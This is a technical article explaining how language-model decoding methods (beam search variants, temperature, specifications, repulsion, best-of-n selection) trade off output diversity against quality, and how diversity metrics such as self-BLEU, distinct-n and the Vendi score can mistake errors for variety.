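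Lin and colleagues' beam sizes, from 1 to 15, are mostly below the range where translation quality collapses. In Meister and colleagues' test, raising the beam size k from 5 to 10 lowered BLEU by 0.12 points. Small changes in beam size are therefore fairly harmless to quality but add little variety, while k = 500 without a correction changes the output a great deal by leaving out much of the text.

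### Beam search for advertisements

The best beam size also depends on the kind of text. Aoki, Murakami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Diversity and Quality in Ad Text Generation*, asked language models to rephrase 798 Japanese advertisements of at most 15 full-width characters. For beam search, they took the five most probable candidates from one beam. Diversity is 1 minus the average BLEU between the five texts. The click score divides the predicted click rate of the new texts by that of the human-written ones, and consistency is the BERTScore against the input. These are the results for calm3, a Japanese model with 22 billion parameters:

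| Method | Diversity | Click score | Consistency | Within length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, k = 5 | 0.682 | 0.979 | 0.803 | 93.7% |
| Beam search, k = 7 | 0.697 | 0.980 | 0.832 | 93.9% |
| Beam search, k = 10 | 0.702 | 0.980 | 0.831 | 93.2% |
| Beam search, k = 12 | 0.699 | 0.980 | 0.832 | 93.3% |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 0.890 | 0.974 | 0.808 | 90.9% |

Aoki and colleagues point out that, unlike in translation, quality improved up to a certain beam size, perhaps because advertisements are so short. Almost all of the improvement is a jump in consistency between k = 5 and k = 7. The click score rises by only 0.001, which means little for a measure that agreed with people's choice of the more attractive text only 61% of the time. Part of the jump in consistency may occur because the program has to return every candidate in the beam when k = 5 but can leave out the two least probable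 when k = 7.

Changing the beam size hardly affected diversity, which stayed between 0.68 and 0.70. Taking more sentences from a beam of fixed size had a larger effect, raising diversity from 0.630 for the top two candidates to 0.737 for the top ten. Consistency fell slightly, from 0.836 to 0.829, as did the share of sentences within the length limit, from 93.7% to 92.5%.

BLEU drops sharply when one word changes in a short text, so even near-duplicates can have a diversity of 0.7. Changing the third word of a six-word text alters all three of its four-word sequences, while changing one word in the middle of a 20-word sentence alters only four of 17.

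### Large language models and reasoning steps

According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, beam search suits dialogue and stories less well because their length can vary so much. But researchers have adapted it to reasoning by searching over whole steps of an argument instead of tokens.

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested this version with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. At each step, the program samples k continuations for each of k partial solutions and keeps the k continuations with the best scores. The score was either the model's own perplexity or the output of a process reward model, a separate model trained to recognise correct steps. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

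| Model | Perplexity, k = 1 → 4 | Reward model, k = 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 → 71.4 | 71.7 → 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 → 54.3 | 59.2 → 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 → 38.5 | 42.3 → 51.2 |

A larger beam helped all three models when the steps were chosen with a trained scorer, but didn't noticeably help any of them when the steps were chosen by perplexity. Llama and Mistral appeared to get worse with perplexity, but the drops are only about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, so they could be due to chance.

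Dalal and colleagues explain the difference by the errors in the scores. When a program picks the highest of many inaccurate scores, it tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose that one of n candidates is correct, that its true quality exceeds the others' by Δ, and that the scoring errors have standard deviation s. The best wrong candidate then gains about s√(2 log(n − 1)) from lucky errors, which cancels its disadvantage when

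n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2s²)

If Δ = s, this happens with fewer than three candidates. If Δ = 2.33s, it takes about 16, which corresponds to k = 4.

This explains why a larger beam helps little when the scorer is poor, but not why it would do worse than no search. Under the same assumptions, a candidate picked at random is correct with probability 1/n. Picking the highest-scoring candidate always does better, because the correct candidate scores higher on average. Search would do worse only if wrong steps systematically had better perplexity than correct ones, much as short sentences get higher scores from the translation models.

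### Building variety into the search

Instead of changing k and hoping for a different winner, a developer can change the search so that it looks for different sentences. Vijayakumar and colleagues' diverse beam search divides the beam into groups. The first group searches as usual. In the simplest version, each later group chooses its next word by

log p(word) − λ × (number of earlier groups that chose the word at this step)

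Subtracting λ is the same as dividing the probability by e^λ. Take the right-hand headline model, with two groups of one sentence each. The first group writes "Great vacuum", and the second depends on λ:

| λ | Probability divided by | Second headline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | Great suction |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | Lightweight vacuum |
| 3 | 20.1 | Lightweight design |

At λ = 0.5 the penalty is too weak to replace "Great", but it adds up across groups. With four groups, the penalty on "Great" would reach 1.5 in the last group, which would switch to "Lightweight". At λ = 3 the program rejects "vacuum" after "Lightweight" although its probability is 0.9. In a real vocabulary, a penalty this strong can exclude words that the grammar needs. Vijayakumar and colleagues report that very high values produced ungrammatical output and that values from 0.2 to 0.8 worked well for most tasks.

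With 20 captions per image, diverse beam search raised the number of distinct four-word sequences, adjusted for length, from 5.67 to 13.44. The paper describes an increase of almost 300%, but its scores give increases of 137% here and 193% on the other caption dataset. The best of the 20 captions also improved slightly, from 27.34 to 28.09 on SPICE, a measure of caption quality. People preferred the diverse captions for about half of the simple images and 84% of the complex ones, which have more things to describe.

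The score of the best caption does not measure the quality of the other 19. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) point out in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* that a set of one good translation and otherwise random sentences would do well on both best score and diversity, so they also report average quality.

The paper's own method, stochastic beam search, adds a random number to the log-probability of every possible sentence and returns the k sentences with the highest totals. The numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, generated as −log(−log U), with U drawn evenly between 0 and 1. This noise makes the result the same as sampling k sentences one after another without repeats. In the right-hand headline model, "Great vacuum" comes first with probability 0.28. If it does, "Lightweight vacuum" comes second with probability 0.18/0.72 = 0.25.

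No program can list every possible sentence, so the algorithm works from the first word onwards. It gives each partial sentence a score equal to the highest total among all its possible completions, then draws random scores for its continuations so that the highest of them equals that score. Ordinary beam search on these scores finds exactly the k sentences that a full list would have given. An improbable opening that draws a high score passes it on to one of its continuations, whereas a program that drew scores independently at each step would probably drop that opening soon afterwards.

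Avoiding repeats can lower average quality. If one translation has probability 0.8, five ordinary samples contain it four times on average. Stochastic beam search returns it at most once, so the other four must come from sentences that share the remaining 0.2. When Kool and colleagues translated 3,003 sentences from English to French, ordinary sampling had a higher average BLEU but less diversity than stochastic beam search, which they suggest may be because it repeated good translations. Stochastic beam search gave much more diversity than diverse beam search at the same BLEU. At temperatures below 0.5, its best translation was about as good as that of ordinary beam search.

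The best translation from diverse beam search was worse than the best from ordinary beam search, the opposite of what Vijayakumar and colleagues had found with an older translation model. In the advertising study, diverse beam search with five groups did better than ordinary beam search with k = 5 on every measure, raising diversity from 0.682 to 0.824 and consistency from 0.803 to 0.826. With twelve groups, diversity fell to 0.739, perhaps because the program still returned only the five most probable texts, which tend to be alike. With five groups, giving the model 15 worked examples instead of three improved all three quality scores and left diversity almost unchanged, at 0.830. *Determinantal Beam Search* (2021), which scores the candidates at each step as a set instead of one by one, also produced more varied translations than ordinary beam search, with very little loss of BLEU.

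## Must more variety cost quality?

Some of the methods above added variety with little or no loss of quality. Noise improved PRISM's stories, and diverse beam search with five groups beat ordinary beam search on every measure in the advertising study. Such gains are possible even though a short mathematical argument seems to rule them out, because the argument, while correct, is about how probable an output is rather than how good it is.

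### The argument from probability

Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives to a complete output x. Suppose a developer can replace p with any other distribution q, and wants outputs that are varied but still probable under the original model. The developer could choose the q that maximises

E_q[log p(x)] + T × H(q)

The first term is the average log-probability of the outputs. The second is the entropy of q, multiplied by a weight T that says how much variety is worth. To find the best q, define

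q_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(x)^(1/T) over all possible outputs. Then log p(x) = T log q_T(x) + T log Z, and substituting this turns the objective into

T log Z − T × KL(q ‖ q_T)

The KL term is zero when q equals q_T and positive otherwise, so q_T maximizes the objective. A distribution with the same entropy but a higher average log-probability would score higher than q_T, so none can exist. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues prove an equivalent result.

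When temperature is applied to the probabilities of complete outputs, raising it increases entropy and lowers the average log-probability, unless all outputs are equally probable. If log-probability measured quality, more variety would always reduce quality, and temperature would give the highest possible quality at each level of variety.

Ordinary temperature sampling doesn't achieve even this, because it adjusts one token at a time. In an example from the same paper, two outputs start with A, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, and two start with B, with probability 0.25 each. Applying T = 0.5 to complete outputs squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises A's share from 50% to 0.17/0.295, or 58%. Sampling token by token leaves A at 50% at any temperature, because A and B are equally likely at the first step.

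### Probable outputs are not always good

Suppose a model gives three rewrites of a sentence probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and readers rate them 3, 5 and 4 out of 5. Changing the temperature then has these effects:

| T | Entropy | Average log-probability | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | −0.69 | 3.41 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 1.04 | −1.09 | 3.86 |

With more variety, the log-probability must fall, but the rating rises because readers like the most probable rewrite least. Whether variety lowers quality therefore depends on how closely human ratings follow the model's probabilities.

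Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues measured how text quality varies with probability, using a version of the 2019 language model GPT-2. They chose 100 continuations of news-style prompts to cover a wide range of probabilities and asked 146 crowd workers to rate them. Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap. For a continuation of 30 tokens, the length they used in their main experiment, −58.09 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.14 per token.

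In their examples for a prompt about a company's phone menu, a continuation with a log-probability of −229 was nonsense, one at −86 was reasonable, and one at −23 mostly copied the prompt.

Ordinary sampling rarely reaches the likelihood trap, the range where more probable outputs tend to be worse, because outputs in that range had a combined probability of less than 0.5%. Below that range, more probable outputs tend to be better, so the trade-off holds for most sampled text. Greedy decoding, very low temperatures and large beams can reach the trap, where a little more variety may also improve quality.

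The researchers also tested the distribution q_T directly, using a method called selective sampling. It draws a complete output from the model and accepts it with probability proportional to p(x)^(1/T − 1), so the accepted outputs follow q_T. To avoid the trap, it rejects any output above the turning point. In a comparison based on more than 38,000 pairs of ratings, selective sampling did worse than temperature, top-k and top-p sampling at the same entropy.

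Part of the reason may be the fixed cut-off, which removed almost nothing for some prompts and nearly half of the outputs for others. But total probability also seems to leave out something readers care about. When workers compared pairs of continuations with the same total log-probability, they preferred those sampled at T = 0.7 to those sampled from the unmodified model. The paper's proposed explanation is that token-by-token methods favour text in which each word is fairly probable given the words before it, which is different from text with a high total probability.

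### Moving along a curve and shifting it

A quality-diversity curve shows how the quality and diversity of a system's output change as one setting, such as T or σ, varies. Changing the setting moves the system along its curve, which usually raises one measure and lowers the other. Changing the system itself can shift the curve, so that quality is higher at the same diversity. The Pareto frontier is the set of results, across all available systems, that no other result matches or beats on both measures.

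Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, used a model that paraphrases questions by refining random vectors, step by step, into word embeddings. At each step, the program makes one prediction with the original question as input and one without it, then multiplies the difference between them by a guidance scale s. Raising s above 1 traded diversity for quality, making the paraphrases closer to human ones but more alike. Raising it too far lowered quality as well as diversity.

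Buzzard then tried clamping, which replaces each predicted vector with the nearest word embedding at every step. BLEU against human paraphrases rose from 30.75 to 34.24, but self-BLEU rose from 59.54 to 81.76, which means the paraphrases became much less varied. To restore variety, Buzzard chose at random among nearby words instead of always taking the nearest. At the same self-BLEU, this version had a higher BLEU than the model without clamping, so quality improved without a loss of variety. Too much randomness still ruined the paraphrases.

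For ordinary language models, the choice of sampling method matters mainly when diversity is low. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues compared temperature, top-k, top-p and selective sampling at five settings each. Temperature, top-k and top-p were about equally good at high entropy, but at low entropy top-p was best and temperature worst.

Training can change both diversity and quality far more. A base model has learned only to predict text, while an aligned model has had further training to follow instructions and give answers people want. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took ten answers per prompt from both versions of Llama-3-8B. The base model's answers fell into an average of 8.13 groups with different meanings, compared with 2.58 for the aligned model. Another language model scored the base model's answers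 1.28 for quality and the aligned model's 7.62.

The base model was 3.15 times as diverse as the aligned model, and the aligned model scored 6.34 points higher on quality, which is a large gap. The paper describes the aligned model's quality as 5.95 times as high, but that ratio means little because such quality scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to both scores would shrink the ratio to 1.56 without changing which answers are better.

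Wang, Yang and colleagues combined the two models in a method called BACo, in which a simple rule determines which model writes each word. In the best version, the aligned model writes the next token if its most probable choice is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model writes it if the probability of its top choice is below a threshold, which suggests that several continuations are plausible. Raising the threshold makes the text more varied because the base model writes more of it.

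BACo, which combines a base model with an aligned one, had an average area of 0.403 under curves plotted for many pairs of diversity and quality measures. The best rival, an earlier method that also combines a base and an aligned model, averaged 0.261. On the one dataset where it was tested, combining two aligned models instead gave an area of only 0.014, compared with 0.474 for BACo, so the base model is essential.

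BACo contributed 32.7% of the Pareto frontier, less than the 39.0% contributed by the aligned model at various temperatures. The aligned model's advantage came from measures of word variety, where, according to the paper, high temperatures produced long, poor texts that still scored well. On measures of meaning, BACo led by 40.5% to 29.2%. The rule for choosing between the models may matter less than it appears, since switching at random gave an area of 0.451 on the dataset where the best rule gave 0.474. However, random switching did much worse on some measures of meaning.

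Four expert annotators also compared BACo with the aligned model at settings where the automatic quality scores were nearly equal. On one set of prompts, they rated the quality of BACo's answers 4.04 out of 5 and the aligned model's 2.83, and found BACo's more diverse in 79% of comparisons. On a second set, the ratings were 3.83 and 3.44, and they found BACo's answers more diverse in 63.9% of comparisons. The annotators therefore saw a difference in quality that the automatic scores did not reflect.

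### Why a higher temperature may not bring new stories

The loss of variety in aligned models is hard to undo with temperature. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, collected 44 story prompts from Reddit, with human stories for each, and had ten language models write stories for the same prompts. They then compared the stories by asking which of two had a plot more similar to that of a reference story. When human annotators checked this comparison, the two judging each case agreed 86% of the time.

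When one candidate came from the same writer as the reference, an automatic judge picked it in most cases for all ten models, and in more than 80% of cases for nearly all the larger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. When both the reference and that candidate were human stories, the figure was only 30.8%. (The "same writer" here is people in general, since different people wrote the human stories.)

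Thennal and Hatzel then varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1 for three versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B, taken from successive stages of training. For the earliest version, trained only on example answers, the share fell from 99.2% at T = 0.2 to 76.9% at T = 1. Temperature hardly affected the other two, which had further training on human preferences or with rewards. Changing the cut-off for top-p sampling had no consistent effect on any version.

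The experiment stopped at T = 1 and covered only one small model family, so it does not rule out an effect at higher temperatures or in larger models. But the researchers also gave the larger models all the earlier stories and asked for a new one as different from them as possible. This made the stories somewhat less similar, though they remained much closer to each other than to human ones.

Their explanation is that preference training concentrates so much probability on a few words that temperature can no longer restore sensible alternatives. Suppose that the next word decides the plot. The usual word has a probability of 0.989, a good alternative has 0.01, and 1,000 unsuitable words share the remaining 0.001 equally. Raising T from 1 to 2 changes the chances as follows:

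| Next word | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual plot | 98.9% | 47.5% |
| Good alternative | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Any unsuitable word | 0.1% | 47.7% |

The alternative plot becomes about five times as likely, but nonsense becomes nearly 500 times as likely. Applying top-p sampling with p = 0.9 after temperature scaling would not help much, because it would still allow about 790 of the unsuitable words.

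A different cut-off can make high temperatures usable. Top-nσ sampling keeps only the tokens whose raw scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest raw score. Raising the temperature shrinks the standard deviation and the gaps between scores by the same factor, so the method keeps the same tokens at every temperature. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. At T = 2, agents built on Qwen3.5 models solved none of the problems with top-p or top-k sampling and 46% to 62% with top-nσ. This is evidence that unsuitable tokens cause much of the damage at high temperatures, though solving more problems does not mean the solutions are more varied.

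High temperature can also change the wording of a response without changing its final answer. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that four models often repeated themselves when the word "Wait" was added to make them continue reasoning after they had finished. Raising the temperature to about 2 greatly reduced the repetition but lowered accuracy for most of the models. In three of the four, a large proportion of the final answers stayed the same.

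Some models also cap the temperature. Three of the models in that study accepted only values below 2, so the researchers used 1.99.

### Varying the instructions

Another approach is to decide what should differ before the model starts writing. Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, write each output as y_i = G(x, z_i), where x is the user's request and z_i is an extra input that changes with each output. This extra input could be a meaningless random string or a short written specification, such as "satirical tone, told by the villain, focus on regret".

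They tested two ways to write the specifications automatically. In the outline method, the model lists 20 sets of four to six keywords at once, with instructions to make the sets as different as possible. In the keyword method, the model names four ways answers could vary and eight options for each, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. A program then picks combinations that differ in as many respects as possible. In both methods, the model writes one output for each specification.

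The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, with 20 stories for each of 100 prompts. Another language model, GPT-5.3 Chat, scored diversity and quality, each out of 10. Self-BLEU ranges from 0 to 1.

| Method | Judged diversity | Self-BLEU | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request, T = 1 | 5.31 | 0.17 | 8.21 |
| Repeated request, T = 1.5 | 4.74 | 0.07 | 7.91 |
| Random string | 3.74 | 0.28 | 8.01 |
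| Keyword specifications | 6.93 | 0.17 | 8.40 |
| Outline specifications | 8.07 | 0.13 | 8.16 |

Outlines raised judged diversity by more than half and left quality almost unchanged. Raising the temperature lowered both scores, although the wording became much more varied as measured by self-BLEU. The drop in quality is much larger than chance would explain, but the drop in judged diversity is less certain, at about two standard errors if the two sets of scores are treated as independent.

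Raising the temperature did not always lower both diversity and quality. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, a temperature of 1.5 produced an ordinary trade-off, raising the judged diversity of stories from 1.89 to 2.22 and lowering quality from 7.10 to 6.79. On a separate collection of open-ended prompts, the same temperature raised the number of distinct answers among DeepSeek's 20 responses from 17.87 to 19.28, more than either kind of specification did.

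Specifications did not always preserve quality either. With GPT-5-mini, the keyword method lowered the quality score for poems from 8.30 to 7.94, but both methods raised the score for stories by about a point with Qwen3-4B. No human readers checked these scores.

#### How much of the variety reaches the output?

A specification is useful only if the model follows it. To measure this, the researchers define a transmission score:

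I(Y; Z | X) / H(Z | X)

The score is the mutual information between the specifications Z and the outputs Y, divided by the entropy of Z for a given request X. The mutual information measures how much an output reveals about its specification. Suppose there are four equally likely specifications, each combining a happy or sad ending with a first-person or third-person narrator, so their entropy is 2 bits. If the stories follow both instructions, a reader can identify the specification exactly, and the score is 1. If they follow only the instruction about the ending, they reveal 1 bit, and the score is 0.5. If they ignore both, the score is 0.

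The program estimates the score by comparing each output's probability given its own specification with its average probability given ten others. For Qwen3-4B on everyday requests, the score was 0.552 for outlines, 0.464 for keywords and 0.003 for random strings. Unlike the PRISM models, which were trained to use noise, these models had no training in using random strings.

The published scores cannot be literal fractions, though, because the program measures information per token, separately for outputs and specifications. For outlines, the figures imply 1.74 bits per output token and about 3.15 bits per outline token. An output would then reveal more information than its outline contains, unless the outline were more than half as long as the output. But the outlines had only a few keywords, while the prompt asked for outputs of about 200 words. The paper acknowledges that averaging over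 a limited number of specifications makes the estimate too high. The near-zero score for random strings still means that a different string would have made the same output about as probable.

When the researchers forced the keyword specifications to share options on one, two, three or all four dimensions, the outputs became steadily more alike. This supports the conclusion that the specifications cause the variety.

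### Pushing the outputs apart

Separate calls to a model are independent, so they can repeat the same mistake many times. Some recent methods avoid this by making each output depend on the others. These methods suit diffusion language models, which start with a fully blank text and fill it in over many steps, so a program can compare unfinished drafts and adjust them before most of the words are fixed.

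In *Free Lunch for Pass@k?*, Lamont, Walder and colleagues (2026) did this with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion model. For each draft, the program goes through the vocabulary and lists each word's highest probability at any position. It then finds the part of this list that no combination of the earlier drafts' lists can reproduce, and changes the new draft's probabilities to make that part larger. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, the first draft's list is (1, 0) and the second's is (0.8, 0.6). A multiple of the first list can reproduce the 0.8 but not the 0.6, so the program acts to increase the 0.6. The adjustment is weaker when the model's confidence in the draft is low, and it shrinks towards the end of generation.

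They tested the method on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The table gives coverage over 16 attempts, in percent. Moderate repulsion is a setting of 16, and strong repulsion is a setting of 128.

| Test and temperature | No repulsion | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, T = 0 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 38.4 |
| HumanEval, T = 1 | 42.7 | 51.3 | 46.3 |
| HumanEval, T = 2 | 7.7 | 33.7 | 38.5 |
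| GSM8K, T = 0 | 61.0 | 74.6 | 79.0 |
| GSM8K, T = 1 | 81.3 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| GSM8K, T = 2 | 76.5 | 83.1 | 87.5 |

On the programming problems, repulsion up to the moderate setting raised coverage without lowering the accuracy of the average attempt, so the trade-off curve itself shifted. On the math problems, coverage rose but the average attempt became less accurate. A user who takes just one answer to a math problem would therefore get a correct one less often, while a user who can check all 16 would find a correct one more often. Repulsion added only 4% to 6% to the time taken.

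At a temperature of 2, repulsion reduced the measured diversity but raised coverage. Lamont and colleagues suggest that weighting by confidence steers the drafts back towards coherent text when the temperature is too high.

The advantage on math also depended on a limited number of attempts. When each problem got 640 attempts across all temperatures, moderate repulsion raised the number of HumanEval problems solved at least once from 110 to 129, but it solved 195 of the 200 math problems while ordinary sampling solved 198. With so many attempts, random variation alone was enough to solve nearly all the math problems. GSM8K also checks only the final number, so faulty reasoning can succeed by luck.

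*Exploring More to Solve More* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes SAKE, a method that increases variety within a single text instead of comparing several texts. It discourages words whose embeddings are close to those of nearby words. In one example, the unmodified LLaDA model wrote five ideas for pictures of a dog, all with "a blue sky in the background". With SAKE, it described five breeds in five settings.

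On HumanEval, SAKE raised coverage over 32 attempts from 41.1% to 55.8%, while single-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 32.9% to 32.0%. On a second set of programming problems, coverage rose from 48.2% to 56.1%, and accuracy again fell slightly, from 40.2% to 39.0%. Generation was also about 7% slower.

SAKE's gain on HumanEval was measured at T = 0.2, where ordinary attempts are nearly identical. Ordinary sampling at T = 0.7 reached about the same coverage as SAKE at 0.2, so a developer could have obtained much of that variety by raising the temperature.

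### Generating many outputs and keeping the best

A developer can also accept that noise will spoil some outputs and discard those afterwards. *Noisy Parallel Approximate Decoding for Conditional Recurrent Language Model* (Cho, 2016) uses this idea to improve translation. The method runs the decoder M times and adds fresh Gaussian noise to the decoder's internal state before every word. The noise scale at word t is σ₀/t, so the tenth word gets a tenth of the initial noise. Cho chose to reduce the noise this way because uncertainty is usually greatest at the start of a sentence, by Cho's reasoning. The method then computes each translation's probability without noise and returns the most probable one.

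These are Cho's results for English to Czech, with σ₀ = 0.3 for noisy greedy decoding and 0.2 for the noisy beam:

| Method | Runs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 16.66 |
| Ordinary sampling | 50 | 16.76 |
| Noisy greedy decoding | 5 | 17.51 |
| Noisy greedy decoding | 50 | 18.03 |
| Beam search, k = 5 | 1 | 18.56 |
| Beam search, k = 10 | 1 | 18.59 |
| Noisy beam search, k = 10 | 5 | 18.68 |

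Adding noise to the model's internal state produced better candidates than sampling words at random. But 50 noisy greedy runs still did worse than one beam search with k = 5, which needs roughly a tenth of the computation. Adding noise to a beam search with k = 10 multiplied the computation by five and improved the score by only 0.09 points. The runs can be done in parallel on different machines, so the user need not wait much longer, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

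Leaving the noise out of one run guarantees that the chosen translation is at least as probable as the ordinary one, but not that it is better. In Cho's results for greedy decoding, raising σ₀ from 0.3 to 0.5 produced less probable translations with a slightly higher BLEU score of 18.13.

Programs that generate many candidates now often choose among them by something other than probability. They can run tests on code, or take the most common answer to a math problem, a method called self-consistency. SAKE raised the accuracy of this vote on GSM8K from 71.5% to 75.1%, with five answers per problem. Users would see this gain because a vote, unlike coverage, doesn't assume that someone can recognise a correct answer.

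Discarding unusable outputs can maintain quality, but it takes more computation. If a share g of the outputs is usable, a developer needs n/g attempts on average to get n usable ones. If noise lowers g from 80% to 50%, five usable outputs take ten attempts instead of about six. The extra attempts may be worthwhile if the noisy outputs are much more varied, but at g = 5% the developer would have to generate and check 100 outputs.

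Picking a single winner also removes most of the variety that the noise created. If a program draws five times from the earlier three rewrites, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and returns the most probable one drawn, it returns the first rewrite 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵), and the average rating falls from 3.70 to 3.02. If it returns the one that readers rate highest, the average rises to 4.75, but it still returns the second rewrite 83% of the time. A developer who wants several options should instead keep every distinct output that passes a quality threshold. With a threshold of 4, the user can choose between two rewrites, provided both were among the five draws.

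## How can each side be measured without counting errors as variety?

Suppose a generator with far too much noise returns these five outputs for one input:

- lamp gravel Tuesday seldom orange
- forty whistle beneath canoe legal
- pepper although radius sing mattress
- curtain eleven brave of tunnel
- soon magnet dairy whom elbow

No word occurs twice, so self-BLEU is zero and the diversity score is 100, the maximum. Style sampling, the most varied method in Lin and colleagues' study, scored 58.29.

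Distinct-n, another common measure, is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-word sequences, including repeats. The table compares the five strings with two of the vacuum-cleaner rewrite sets.

| Outputs | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three near-copies | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Three good, varied rewrites | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Five strings of unrelated words | 1.00 | 1.00 |

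Neither formula accounts for whether a sentence makes sense. Most diversity measures depend on how far apart the outputs are, and a broken sentence is usually far from everything else, including other broken sentences. Noise that ruins a few outputs can therefore raise the diversity score.

Measures that use a language model instead of word counts can also count errors as variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) uses a language model to measure how hard the last of several responses to a prompt is to predict from the others, in bits per byte. Ten paraphrases scored 0.16, and ten coherent responses of several kinds scored 0.31. But a mixture of coherent and incoherent responses scored 0.91, and random characters scored 6.68. The paper therefore multiplies this number by a measure of coherence, which gives random characters the lowest score.

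### What different measures detect

Self-BLEU and distinct-n measure only differences in wording. "It weighs very little" and "This vacuum is light" share no words, so both metrics score them as completely different.

Embedding measures track meaning more closely. A separate model turns each output into a vector, and the score is the average distance between the vectors. Paraphrases usually get similar vectors, but *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) cautions that such scores cannot separate new ideas from new wording. It is also uncertain how these measures score broken text, because researchers typically train embedding models on human writing, as Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*.

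An average distance is hard to interpret, since it doesn't tell a user how many options there are. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology that gives an effective number of different items:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of K/n, where K is the table of similarities between the n outputs, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. They add up to 1, and they show how evenly the set spreads over independent kinds of output. For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, which gives:

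| Similarity s | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.95, 0.05 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1.00 |

If the outputs fall evenly into completely different groups, going from four groups to eight doubles the Vendi score but raises the average distance between two random draws only from 0.75 to 0.875.

The Vendi score depends on the similarity measure. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes versions based on word overlap and on embeddings, so scores from two papers may measure different things. With word overlap, the five strings of unrelated words score 5, the maximum for five outputs.

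*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting called the order, which changes how much rare items count. For a set of eight copies of one good sentence and two unrelated pieces of gibberish, the eigenvalues are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The ordinary score, which has order 1, is 1.89. With order 0.1 it rises to 2.85, and with infinite order, which is the most sensitive to duplicates, it falls to 1.25. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for diversity, alongside a separate measure of quality. A low order is risky for a noisy generator because the rare items are often errors.

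Another approach is to group outputs by meaning and count the groups. *NoveltyBench* (2025) does this with a classifier trained on 1,000 pairs of outputs that people had labelled as equivalent or not. The near-copies about the vacuum cleaner would probably count as one output. However, Khoriaty and colleagues put the classifier's accuracy at 79%. Five strings of nonsense could also still form five groups.

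### Testing the measures against people

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, an early test of diversity measures, Tevet and Berant (2020) generated sets of ten outputs at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and checked whether each measure rose with temperature. In a separate test of content diversity, crowd workers wrote five different responses to a prompt, then chose one and rephrased it five times. A measure of content diversity should score the different responses higher than the rephrasings.

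The table gives the range over three tasks: ending a story, replying to a comment and completing a three-word prompt. Accuracy is the share of sets that the best possible cut-off would sort correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Correlation with temperature | Accuracy on content |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 to 0.91 | 67% to 77% |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.65 to 0.80 | 79% to 90% |
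| Human ratings | 0.69 to 0.81 | 81% to 95% |

Distinct-n scores tracked temperature more closely than human ratings did, but distinct-n was much worse than people at detecting differences in content. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mainly changes the form of a text. Errors may also have strengthened the link between distinct-n and temperature. At a temperature of 1.1, one story ending was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." Hardly any other output would contain the same word sequences, so distinct-n would count them as diversity.

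Human ratings have a different weakness. In a pilot, Tevet and Berant found that people gave low diversity ratings to varied but poor sets. In the final questionnaire, they therefore had workers rate the quality of one response first and told them to ignore quality when rating diversity.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that people also give bad stories less credit for diversity when the stories come from newer systems. Three people rated each set of five stories. One system scored only 1.79 out of 5 for quality, while the other two scored about 4, and its diversity relative to theirs was lower in the human ratings than in the automatic ones. Discounting bad stories makes sense for someone who wants usable options, but the diversity rating then partly measures quality.

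Automatic measures can agree well with people when there are no errors to discount. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the Vendi score ranked sets of ideas the same way as the majority of annotators in 87% of cases. The annotators had confirmed that all the sets were coherent, on topic and plausible, so the result is little evidence of how well the score would agree with people on sets that noise has damaged.

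### Same meaning, different form

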